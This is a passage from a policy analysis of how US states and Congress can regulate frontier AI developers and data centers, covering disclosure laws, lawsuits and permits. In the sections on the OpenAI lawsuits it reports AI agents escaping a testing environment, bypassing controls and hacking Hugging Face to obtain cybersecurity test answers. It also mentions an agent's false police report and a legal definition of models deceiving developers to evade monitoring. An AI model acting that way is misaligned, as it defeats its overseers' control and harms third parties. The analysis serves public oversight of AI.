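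Section 8 is still reasonable, because somebody has to be able to stop a model that is about to cause a disaster. But the sponsors designed the bill for accidents and misuse by private actors, so a person who fears abuse by the president would want to add a safeguard, such as requiring a judge's approval for any order that exempts federal agencies.

### A federal floor and the new Congress

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Trahan's position changed. On November 19 she published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) calls the transparency rules in the July bill "table stakes". She now wants independent evaluators to have embedded access to the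 largest AI companies and developers to report near misses as well as incidents.

She would also give the government more power over models. The July bill lets the Secretary act only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Under the new version, the government could order specific corrections or pause a model if the developer had failed to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately. Because that standard is easier to meet, officials would probably use the power more often.

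A federal floor would reopen the possibility of a state key, but Broadband Breakfast raises the difficult question of who decides whether a state law is more protective. A 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents clearly protects people better than a 72-hour one. But if Ohio required its own approval before any large training run, the rule would guard against a reckless developer and could also delay a model that hospitals needed to defend against cyberattacks. A court would have to decide which effect counted, unless Congress settled this in the bill.

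Trahan's revision is one of several competing proposals. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, and the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released her own broad draft earlier in the year.

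H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. His 2025 order called for a national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws, while a federal floor would let states pass stronger ones. Either he would have to accept stronger state laws, or Democrats would have to accept something like the July version. If neither does, the three frontier safety laws stay in force and other states can pass more.

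## What frontier AI safety laws let a state do

The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly make developers disclose their safety plans, risk assessments and any serious incidents. If a developer breaks the law, the state's attorney general can sue for a fine. None of the laws lets an official stop a training run or block a model's release.

The laws apply to developers, wherever their machines are. None of the five largest data centers is in California, New York or Illinois, the states that regulate frontier developers. Ohio has no such law for its governor to use, although anyone in Ohio can read what developers publish to comply with California's.

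### The three laws side by side

All three laws cover companies that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and place the heaviest duties on those earning more than $500 million a year. California's law counts later fine-tuning toward that total, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The laws differ mainly in their audit requirements, deadlines and penalties, as the comparison in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) shows.

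| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Framework must cover the developer's own use of its models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
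| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

Most provisions of Illinois's law take effect in 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Illinois has also reserved AI regulation to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so Chicago cannot add its own rules.

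The central document in each law is the safety framework, in which a large developer explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects the model's weights from theft. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives California some influence over decisions it does not otherwise control. If a company promises in its framework to stop training when a model becomes too dangerous, it breaks the law if it continues. But the company writes the framework and can change it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so a developer under pressure from Washington could drop the promise, continue training and tell the public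 a month later.

A company can also use a powerful model internally before anyone outside has access to it. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

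The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. (Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.)

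A developer that loses control of a model may not have to report it if the model damages only computers. California and Illinois both shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

California could also stop receiving reports of these incidents directly. Its Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if that rule does not require any report to California. The state might then learn only what the federal executive chose to share, which would make it less able to check the executive.

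### Fines without a power to stop

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. California does not even require notice that a training run has begun. New York and Illinois require large developers to keep current ownership information on file with the state, and a legislature could build a licensing system on such a register.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The highest, $3 million, is 0.6 percent of the revenue at which the heaviest duties begin. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly cap total fines for a continuing violation, so a company that broke the law in several ways could owe much more.

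The attorney general also has to find out about a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53's enforcement for depending on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois's audits should help detect violations, although an auditor who finds a problem cannot stop the model. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the law.

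California's attorney general may be able to get a court order indirectly. The state's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop an unlawful business practice, which can include breaking another statute. If a developer promised in its framework to pause and then didn't, a judge could perhaps order it to. Nobody seems to have tried this with SB 53, and it would work only if the developer had made such a promise and not yet withdrawn it.

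### What SB 1047 would have added

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, was much stronger. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes.

The bill also covered data centers. According to a California Assembly committee analysis written while the bill was still changing, operators of computing clusters had to know who their customers were and be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model.

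The developer and the cluster operator would have controlled these switches, and no state official could have used them directly. The attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction, but the company could have obeyed it easily because it would already have built the means to do so. For violations that caused serious harm or imminently threatened public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If the computing cost $1 billion, the fine for a first violation could have been $100 million, 100 times the maximum under SB 53.

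Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He then convened a group of experts, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53 enacted a reduced version of those recommendations. According to a later California Assembly analysis, SB 53's sponsors made several concessions to reduce opposition, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping audits that would have begun in 2030, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

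The rule on computing clusters is probably the part of SB 1047 most worth copying for a hosting state. It would put the duty on the operator of a building inside the state, who could cut off one customer without cutting power to the rest. But federal contractors' immunity would still protect a federal computing job.

### The government as a source of danger

California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and so does the FRONTIER Act. Illinois and New York follow California's definitions so closely that the same exclusion probably applies there.

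The exclusion does not protect unlawful activity, but the developer is the first to judge what is lawful when it considers whether to report. If government lawyers have told the company that a project is legal, it has a good excuse to report nothing. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a secrecy clause might override a duty to disclose.

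Deleting the exclusion would not help much, because SB 53 covers only the same three dangers as the FRONTIER Act: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight, and loss of control.

Suppose a president used frontier models to plan and run an illegal crackdown that killed hundreds of protesters with ordinary guns. If the models did what officials directed, they would not have evaded anyone's control, and humans would have overseen the whole operation, so the deaths would fall outside the definition.

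### A secret deal with an intelligence agency

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco fine-tunes its newest model to identify protest organizers and gives it to an intelligence agency on March 1, 2028, when all three laws will be fully in force. The surveillance is unlawful, and the developer wants to keep it secret.

| Disclosure | Who would see it | When | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
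| Report on a new or substantially modified model (all three) | The public | By March 1 | Perhaps that a modified model exists |
| Changes to the safety framework (all three) | The public | Within 30 days of a change | Probably nothing |
| Incident report (all three) | State officials | 72 hours or 15 days after an incident | Nothing, because surveillance is not an incident |
| Ownership filing (New York and Illinois) | A state agency | Already on file | Who owns the developer, but not who its customers are |
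| Annual audit (Illinois) | The auditor | Within about a year | Perhaps that a federal contract exists |
| Whistleblower's report (California and Illinois) | State officials | When an employee decides to speak | Possibly everything |

The report on the modified model looks promising at first. Under SB 53, giving a model to any third party, including the agency, counts as deploying it, so the developer would have to publish the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions" on using it.

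But the developer has several ways around this duty. If it supplies an existing model without substantial changes, it does not have to issue a new report. A handover does not count as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so the developer and the agency could avoid the duty by calling the project a pilot. A restriction remains generally applicable even if the developer waives it for one agency, so the developer could leave a published ban on mass surveillance unchanged in its report.

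The developer may also redact anything it needs to for national security. It must describe what it removed and why, but only as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator with a subpoena might eventually read that version, but probably only after the protests were over.

An employee is the most likely source of a useful warning. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Illegal surveillance may not fit either category. An engineer who reports it would probably be better protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who tell a government agency about a suspected violation of any state or federal law. Illinois will also require confidential reporting channels for AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's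 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No state law can protect an employee from federal prosecution for revealing classified information.

If the model later escaped the agency's control and someone died, the developer would have to report the incident once it found out. California's attorney general or emergency office could then pass the report to the governor, after strongly considering any risk to national security. The governor might therefore learn of the project, but only after someone had died.

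A state could close part of this gap with a short amendment requiring a developer to tell the attorney general, in confidence, whenever it waives a published restriction for a government customer. The developer would have to disclose only that the waiver exists, not describe the project. The attorney general would then know which company to question. A court might still object, because the law on reporting duties for federal contractors is unsettled.

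### Florida's request for a halt

A state doesn't need a frontier safety law to ask a judge to stop a developer. Florida has no such law, but its Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

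On September 28, Uthmeier asked that court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems. Uthmeier also uses the company's own calls for regulation against it, arguing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

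The motion was still pending in mid-November, more than six weeks later. But according to a Reuters report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had additional safeguards.

This may be the closest a state has come to stopping a frontier training run, and it happened without a ruling. The timing does not prove that Florida caused the pause, since OpenAI was already dealing with the incidents. Because the pause was voluntary, the company could also end it whenever it decided its safeguards were good enough.

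### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case concerns a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked it over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents were running on experimental models and had escaped OpenAI's testing environment. Hugging Face said its investigation indicated that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

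California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the company removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and then tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how carefully it ran such tests. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

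The suit relies on two general laws that predate frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he sued.

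The penalty could be trivial. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, the penalty would total $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement or each affected customer. The court order matters more than the penalty because a judge could require safer testing before OpenAI continues.

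The deception claim is probably easier to prove, since the court can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. But the natural remedy is to make the company stop misleading people, which would not limit what it trains. The nuisance claim could lead to limits on testing, but it is less certain because courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from older homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a drug company's marketing of opioids.

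In an August 26 report on the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to keep them offline and had compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI said it was building more isolated testing environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked OpenAI about the lawsuit but had no response to report that day.

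The investigation has already produced information that disclosure laws did not. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents, according to the complaint. SB 53 may not have required it to report the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody died or suffered physical injury, though the state could argue that it did because the agents had deceived their developer in a way that increased the risk of catastrophe. Subpoenas have limits too. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

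### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California is asking only for one company to fix its practices.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same consumer statute as Bonta. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

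- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's recent warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The harms it describes include an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorized access to an Australian government health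 database.

The companies had little to say at first. Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the others did not immediately respond.

The hacking claim has the clearest legal basis because computer intrusion is already illegal, although it is unclear when a company is responsible for what its agents do. The claim about developing superintelligence is much weaker. No California statute forbids developing it, and an executive's warning about a risk does not make taking the risk unlawful. The nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that the work is "unfair" or a nuisance.

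The companies will probably point out that California considered strict controls in 2024 and chose disclosure in 2025. The state's Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to override a legislature's decision to permit something. The nonprofits can reply that requiring a company to publish its safety plans does not permit whatever it does afterwards.

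Unlike the attorney general, they also have to show that they lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This argument has a reasonable chance of succeeding, because the same court accepted a medical association's diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If the nonprofits win their own suit, a court order would give the companies a much safer legal basis for slowing down together than a private agreement would.

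### When the customer is a federal agency

A state court can reach further than a local official because its orders bind the company. If a California judge ordered OpenAI to stop a training run, the company would have to comply even if the machines were in Texas, provided the case had a sufficient connection to California. A frontier developer's home state could therefore have some control over compute outside its borders.

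This works much less well against the president. If Ohio sued a company for helping a federal agency spy on protesters, a federal statute would probably let the company move the case to federal court, because it was acting under a federal officer. The company would then argue that a state may not control federal work. Even an injunction might come too late, since it would bind the developer, not the agency, which might already have a copy of the model on its own network.

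## State and local control of land and permits

A company that wants to build a large data center needs several permits, usually from more than one government, and a single refusal can stop the project. These governments' power shrinks quickly once the center opens, because the law protects owners who have built with permission.

### The approvals a large data center needs

A data center developer usually has to deal with zoning first. Some places already allow data centers in their industrial zones, so the developer needs no vote. Elsewhere a city council or county board has to rezone the land or grant a special permit, normally after public hearings.

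The developer also needs water for cooling. It can buy water from a city utility or pump it from a river or aquifer, which may require a state permit. Discharging used water into a river requires a permit under the federal Clean Water Act, and most states issue these permits themselves.

Air permits apply to anything on the site that burns fuel, including backup diesel generators and gas turbines. States issue these permits under the federal Clean Air Act, following plans that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. In Memphis, the county health department issues them. Local inspectors then approve the building, and the developers of most large projects also negotiate a tax agreement.

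| Approval | Who usually decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county board | State legislature, state courts |
| Water supply | City utility or state water agency | State legislature, state courts |
| Discharge into a river | State agency, under federal law | EPA, if the permit is too lenient; courts |
| Air pollution | State or local agency, under federal law | EPA, if the permit is too lenient; courts |
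| Building and fire safety | City or county inspectors | State appeals boards, state courts |
| Tax agreement | City, county or state | State legislature, which sets the limits |

The Clean Air Act is mostly a federal floor. In *Alaska v. EPA* (2004), the Supreme Court let the EPA block a new generator at a zinc mine because Alaska had accepted weak pollution controls. The EPA has no general power to issue a permit because a state was too strict. Nor do President Trump's orders to speed up data center construction override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities, as Scarboro and Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Data Center Policy Meets Resistance from State Lawmakers*, point out. (A president can avoid many of these permits by building on federal land.)

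### What refusals have achieved

Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* estimates that opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of projects in 2025. The research firm added up the publicly disclosed values of projects that were delayed or canceled amid local opposition, moratoriums and lawsuits. The total leaves out projects without a disclosed value. But it counts delayed projects at full value, just like canceled ones, and opposition may not have caused every delay. The same page also gives a figure of $152 billion, and the firm sells the project-level data that might explain the difference.

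An earlier count put blocked projects at $18 billion over two years and delayed projects at another $46 billion, according to Exponent (2025). If the proportions were similar in 2025, opponents blocked about $44 billion of projects that year. The pace has since picked up. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

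Developers can also move a blocked project. In August 2025 the Tucson city council unanimously rejected a large data center called Project Blue, and the developer then pursued it on land outside the city limits. All city bans have this weakness, and many are temporary. St. Charles, Missouri, for example, adopted a one-year moratorium the same month.

New York's statewide moratorium is the first in the country. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62, issued on July 14, 2026, pauses new discretionary permits from the state's environmental department for data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. According to Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026), neighboring facilities count as one, so a developer can't avoid the pause by splitting a campus into smaller facilities. The order exempts applications that the department had already accepted as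 complete, and data centers that support manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A company training frontier models might claim the research exemption, though Hochul presumably did not intend it to cover such training.

Hochul promised in a press release that the pause would last at most one year, but her order runs until state officials finish an environmental study and sets no deadline for the study. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20-megawatt threshold and public hearings, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ. That bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision on September 2 (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). Without a statute, a governor can end the moratorium with another order.

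Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped state agencies and municipalities from accepting or approving applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027 (w.media's *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development* (2026)). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April 2026. She said she supported a moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay (Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). The bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

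Both governors thought a pause was justified because of electricity rates and the environment, but both allowed for projects they wanted. Neither pause would have affected data centers already running.

### Counties and states as separate keyholders

A project that satisfies the state may still fail locally. In Orangetown, New York, DataBank wants to add 15 megawatts to a data center, which keeps it under the 50-megawatt threshold in Hochul's order. But the town's planning board voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review of the expansion, according to the Rockland County Business Journal.

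A state that wants data centers can take away local governments' power to block them. The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21b* (2025) bars counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise, lighting or licensing rules to "high impact" data centers certified by the state's commerce secretary. Counties and cities also may not require building permits for these projects or inspect them. The projects must still follow the State Building Code and pay local taxes, and they are entitled to local police and fire protection.

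The law has had little time to produce results. The Intelligencer (2025) reported that West Virginia had seven data centers, compared with more than 650 in Virginia. Two controversial proposals, in Tucker and Mingo counties, predate the law and already had air permits for their gas plants.

In spring 2026, the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a data center development on 40,000 acres, more than twice the area of Manhattan, despite local protests. They cited national security as well as economic benefits, according to The Regulatory Review. A governor who opposed the project could not rely on the county to refuse it and would have to block it through a state permit or a new state law.

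West Virginia's approach takes away local governments' say, so a project needs consent from fewer parties. That is a drawback for someone worried about a president controlling frontier AI compute. But a county board was never likely to be a strong check on the federal government, since its powers come from the state and it has few lawyers.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, has been in a permit dispute over data centers that are already running. At its first one, Colossus in Memphis, the company ran more than 30 temporary gas turbines without air permits. County officials said it didn't need them, contrary to longstanding EPA policy (Floodlight's *A different set of rules*). In July 2025 the county permitted 15 turbines while aerial images showed 24 on the site, according to Belanger (2025), in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. Opponents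 appealed, and a county board upheld the permit by 6 to 1 in December, the Tri-State Defender reported.

xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2, a data center in Tennessee, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. This gave Mississippi regulators authority over much of the data center's power supply. In July 2025, the regulators told xAI that the turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months. The company started with 18 turbines that August. It had 69 by the end of July 2026, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026).

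The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law. In May it asked for an emergency order to halt the pollution while the case continued (The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026)).

Mississippi and the federal government both sided with xAI. Governor Tate Reeves wrote to the court about the company's $20 billion investment in the state and about national security. A Pentagon official said that a government version of Grok, xAI's model, supported the military and had helped in recent attacks on Iran (Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026)). On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, which no administration had ever tried to do in a citizen suit against a private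 company (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*). xAI later told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict" (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026)).

On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled that the Clean Air Act gave it no right to end the suit on its own (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). Four days later the government asked her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection, arguing that the Constitution gives the executive control over enforcing federal law (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). On October 30 she rejected xAI's own request for dismissal, holding that the turbines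 were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that Mississippi's contrary view did not bind her (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

Neither ruling stopped any of the temporary turbines, which xAI had by then been running in Southaven for more than a year. Mississippi and xAI agreed on a schedule for retiring them, starting on August 18, but the state let 13 run past the original 12-month limit because the permanent turbines were late. The newest temporary turbines can stay until July 2027. Mississippi had approved 41 permanent turbines in March, and the NAACP has appealed that permit too.

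An ordinary pollution law could cost an AI company more than the laws written for AI. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation, and it counted at least 27 turbines in its complaint. If the court treated each turbine as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. The largest fine in any frontier safety law is $3 million per violation. However, judges often set penalties far below the maximum.

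Getting a judge to order the turbines to stop will be harder. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, because the military's needs outweighed the possible harm to whales. xAI could make a similar argument for keeping Grok's power on.

Mississippi would have had a stronger case than the NAACP if it had wanted to stop the turbines. The government argues that the Constitution bars private citizens from enforcing federal law against the executive's wishes. That argument would not apply to a state enforcing its own permit rules, because the state would be using its own executive power. Grok's role in targeting would still have made the state's position uncomfortable in court and politically.

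### What a state can do after approval

In the Ohio story, the governor learns about the surveillance project after the data center has opened, so new zoning would be little help. In *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), Ohio's Supreme Court held that a city could not refuse a building permit by changing its zoning after the owner had applied. Other states protect developers later, typically once they have a permit and have spent substantial money relying on it. California is stricter than most. In *Avco v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a developer had spent more than $2 million preparing its land but had no building permit, so it had to comply with a new coastal law.

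Lawyers call this protection a vested right. After a building opens, its owner can generally continue a lawful use even if new zoning forbids it, although some states let local governments phase out such uses over several years.

New health and safety rules can go further and close existing businesses. Los Angeles banned brickmaking in a district that already had a brickyard, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), even though the owner said it cut the land's value from $800,000 to $60,000. A data center owner would surely argue that closing a $20 billion campus was a taking of property that required compensation, and might win under the tests courts use today.

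The existing permits give Ohio several other options. The times below are rough, because procedures differ between states and between kinds of permit.

| Tool | Time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Hours or days | Needs an immediate danger to health or safety |
| Enforcing a permit condition | Weeks or months | The operator can fix the violation and carry on |
| Revoking a permit | Months, or years with appeals | Needs a lawful reason, notice and usually a hearing |
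| Refusing to renew a permit | A wait of up to five years for many air permits | The operator can usually keep running while its application is pending |

In the Ohio scenario, only an emergency order would be fast enough to matter, but emergency powers don't cover dangers like spying on protesters. Permit renewal gives the state a regular chance to reconsider, but the renewal date doesn't depend on what the president is doing. xAI's Memphis permit expires unusually soon, on January 2, 2027, 18 months after the county issued it. Zoning approvals and building permits for finished buildings mostly don't need renewal.

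A state has more leverage when an operator wants something new, such as a permit for its next building or a permanent power plant, because the operator then has a reason to keep state officials happy about the facility it already runs. Mississippi had this leverage in early 2026, when xAI was running unpermitted turbines and asking for approval of 41 more. The state could have made xAI shut down some of the unpermitted turbines first, but its permit board voted unanimously to approve the new ones (Stribling, in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*).

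### Conditions on how the compute is used

Permits routinely limit how much a facility can do. An air permit may cap the fuel that turbines burn or the hours they run, which also limits computing at a data center that depends on those turbines. The cap applies regardless of what the computing is for, so it affects medical research as well as surveillance.

Ohio would probably have trouble using a permit to ban the use of a data center to track peaceful protesters. An agency can impose only the kinds of conditions that its legislature has authorized, and an air pollution agency has no authority over surveillance. Zoning boards have broader powers, but courts expect them to regulate how land is used, not who uses it. In *Dexter v. Town Board of Gates* (1975), New York's highest court struck down a rezoning condition that reserved a site for one supermarket company. Neighbors would notice no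 difference between a data center that tracks protesters and one that forecasts the weather, so a board would probably struggle to justify a surveillance ban as a rule about land use.

The legislature could solve this problem by requiring the condition in every large data center's permit. The Supreme Court's main limit on permit conditions, from *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), would probably not apply, because it covers demands for land or, since a later case, money, and Ohio would be demanding neither. For private customers, the condition would probably be about as lawful as an ordinary state ban on the same conduct. It would add the threat of losing the permit, which a large company might fear more than a fine.

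For a federal customer, the condition would probably fail for the same reason as the licensing rule in *Leslie Miller*, even if it were part of a building permit.

Ohio could instead negotiate a tax agreement that requires a company to repay its tax break if it lets any customer track peaceful protesters. Courts sometimes give states more freedom when they make deals than when they regulate, but that freedom has limits. Massachusetts once refused to buy from companies that did business with Burma. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that policy because it interfered with the president's authority over sanctions. Ohio's clause would be easier to defend if it covered every customer, though a judge might still see it as a penalty for working with the federal government.

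The governor would also have to find out that the company had broken its promise. The agreement could require the company to certify every year that it had kept the promise. A company with a secret contract could then refuse to sign without revealing anything about the project, and the governor would have reason to start asking questions. The federal government might argue that even the refusal disclosed a secret, and the warning could come almost a year after the surveillance began.

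## State and provincial control of electricity

After a data center gets its one-time zoning approval, it still needs electricity for as long as it runs. States regulate most of the companies that sell this electricity, so a state could in principle shut down a data center that has been open for years. No state seems to have given its governor this power. But Texas now requires large new data centers to have equipment that can cut off their power during a shortage, and Quebec lets a cabinet minister refuse to connect them to the grid.

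### Wholesale and retail power

In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island could not regulate the price of electricity that a local company sold to a utility in Massachusetts. No federal agency regulated such sales either, and Congress filled the gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935. Under the act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) now regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. States regulate retail sales to the customers who use the power, along with local distribution lines and the siting of power plants.

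A data center that buys electricity from a utility is a retail customer, whatever its size. In a June order, FERC (2026) acknowledged that states will continue to regulate the terms of retail sales to large loads (customers whose demand is big enough to need special connection rules). States also decide which companies may make those sales and where developers may build.

A governor usually can't give orders to the state's utility commission. Ohio's governor appoints the five commissioners, but for fixed terms and from a nominating council's list. In Georgia, voters elect the commissioners. A governor who wants to use the state's control over electricity may therefore have to persuade several commissioners who are thinking about household bills.

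Some states have less control than Ohio. In most of Tennessee, local utilities buy their power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that also regulates their retail rates. The president appoints the Authority's board. Nebraska is at the other extreme, because public bodies own all its utilities and are mostly exempt from FERC's rate regulation.

In much of the country, a nonprofit grid operator runs the transmission system for many utilities. Ohio's is PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states. FERC approves PJM's rules, so governors mostly have to lobby for changes. In January 2026, governors from all 13 states met White House officials and issued joint principles. Among other things, they wanted PJM to charge the suppliers of new data centers for extra generating capacity unless the data centers brought their own or agreed to power cuts.

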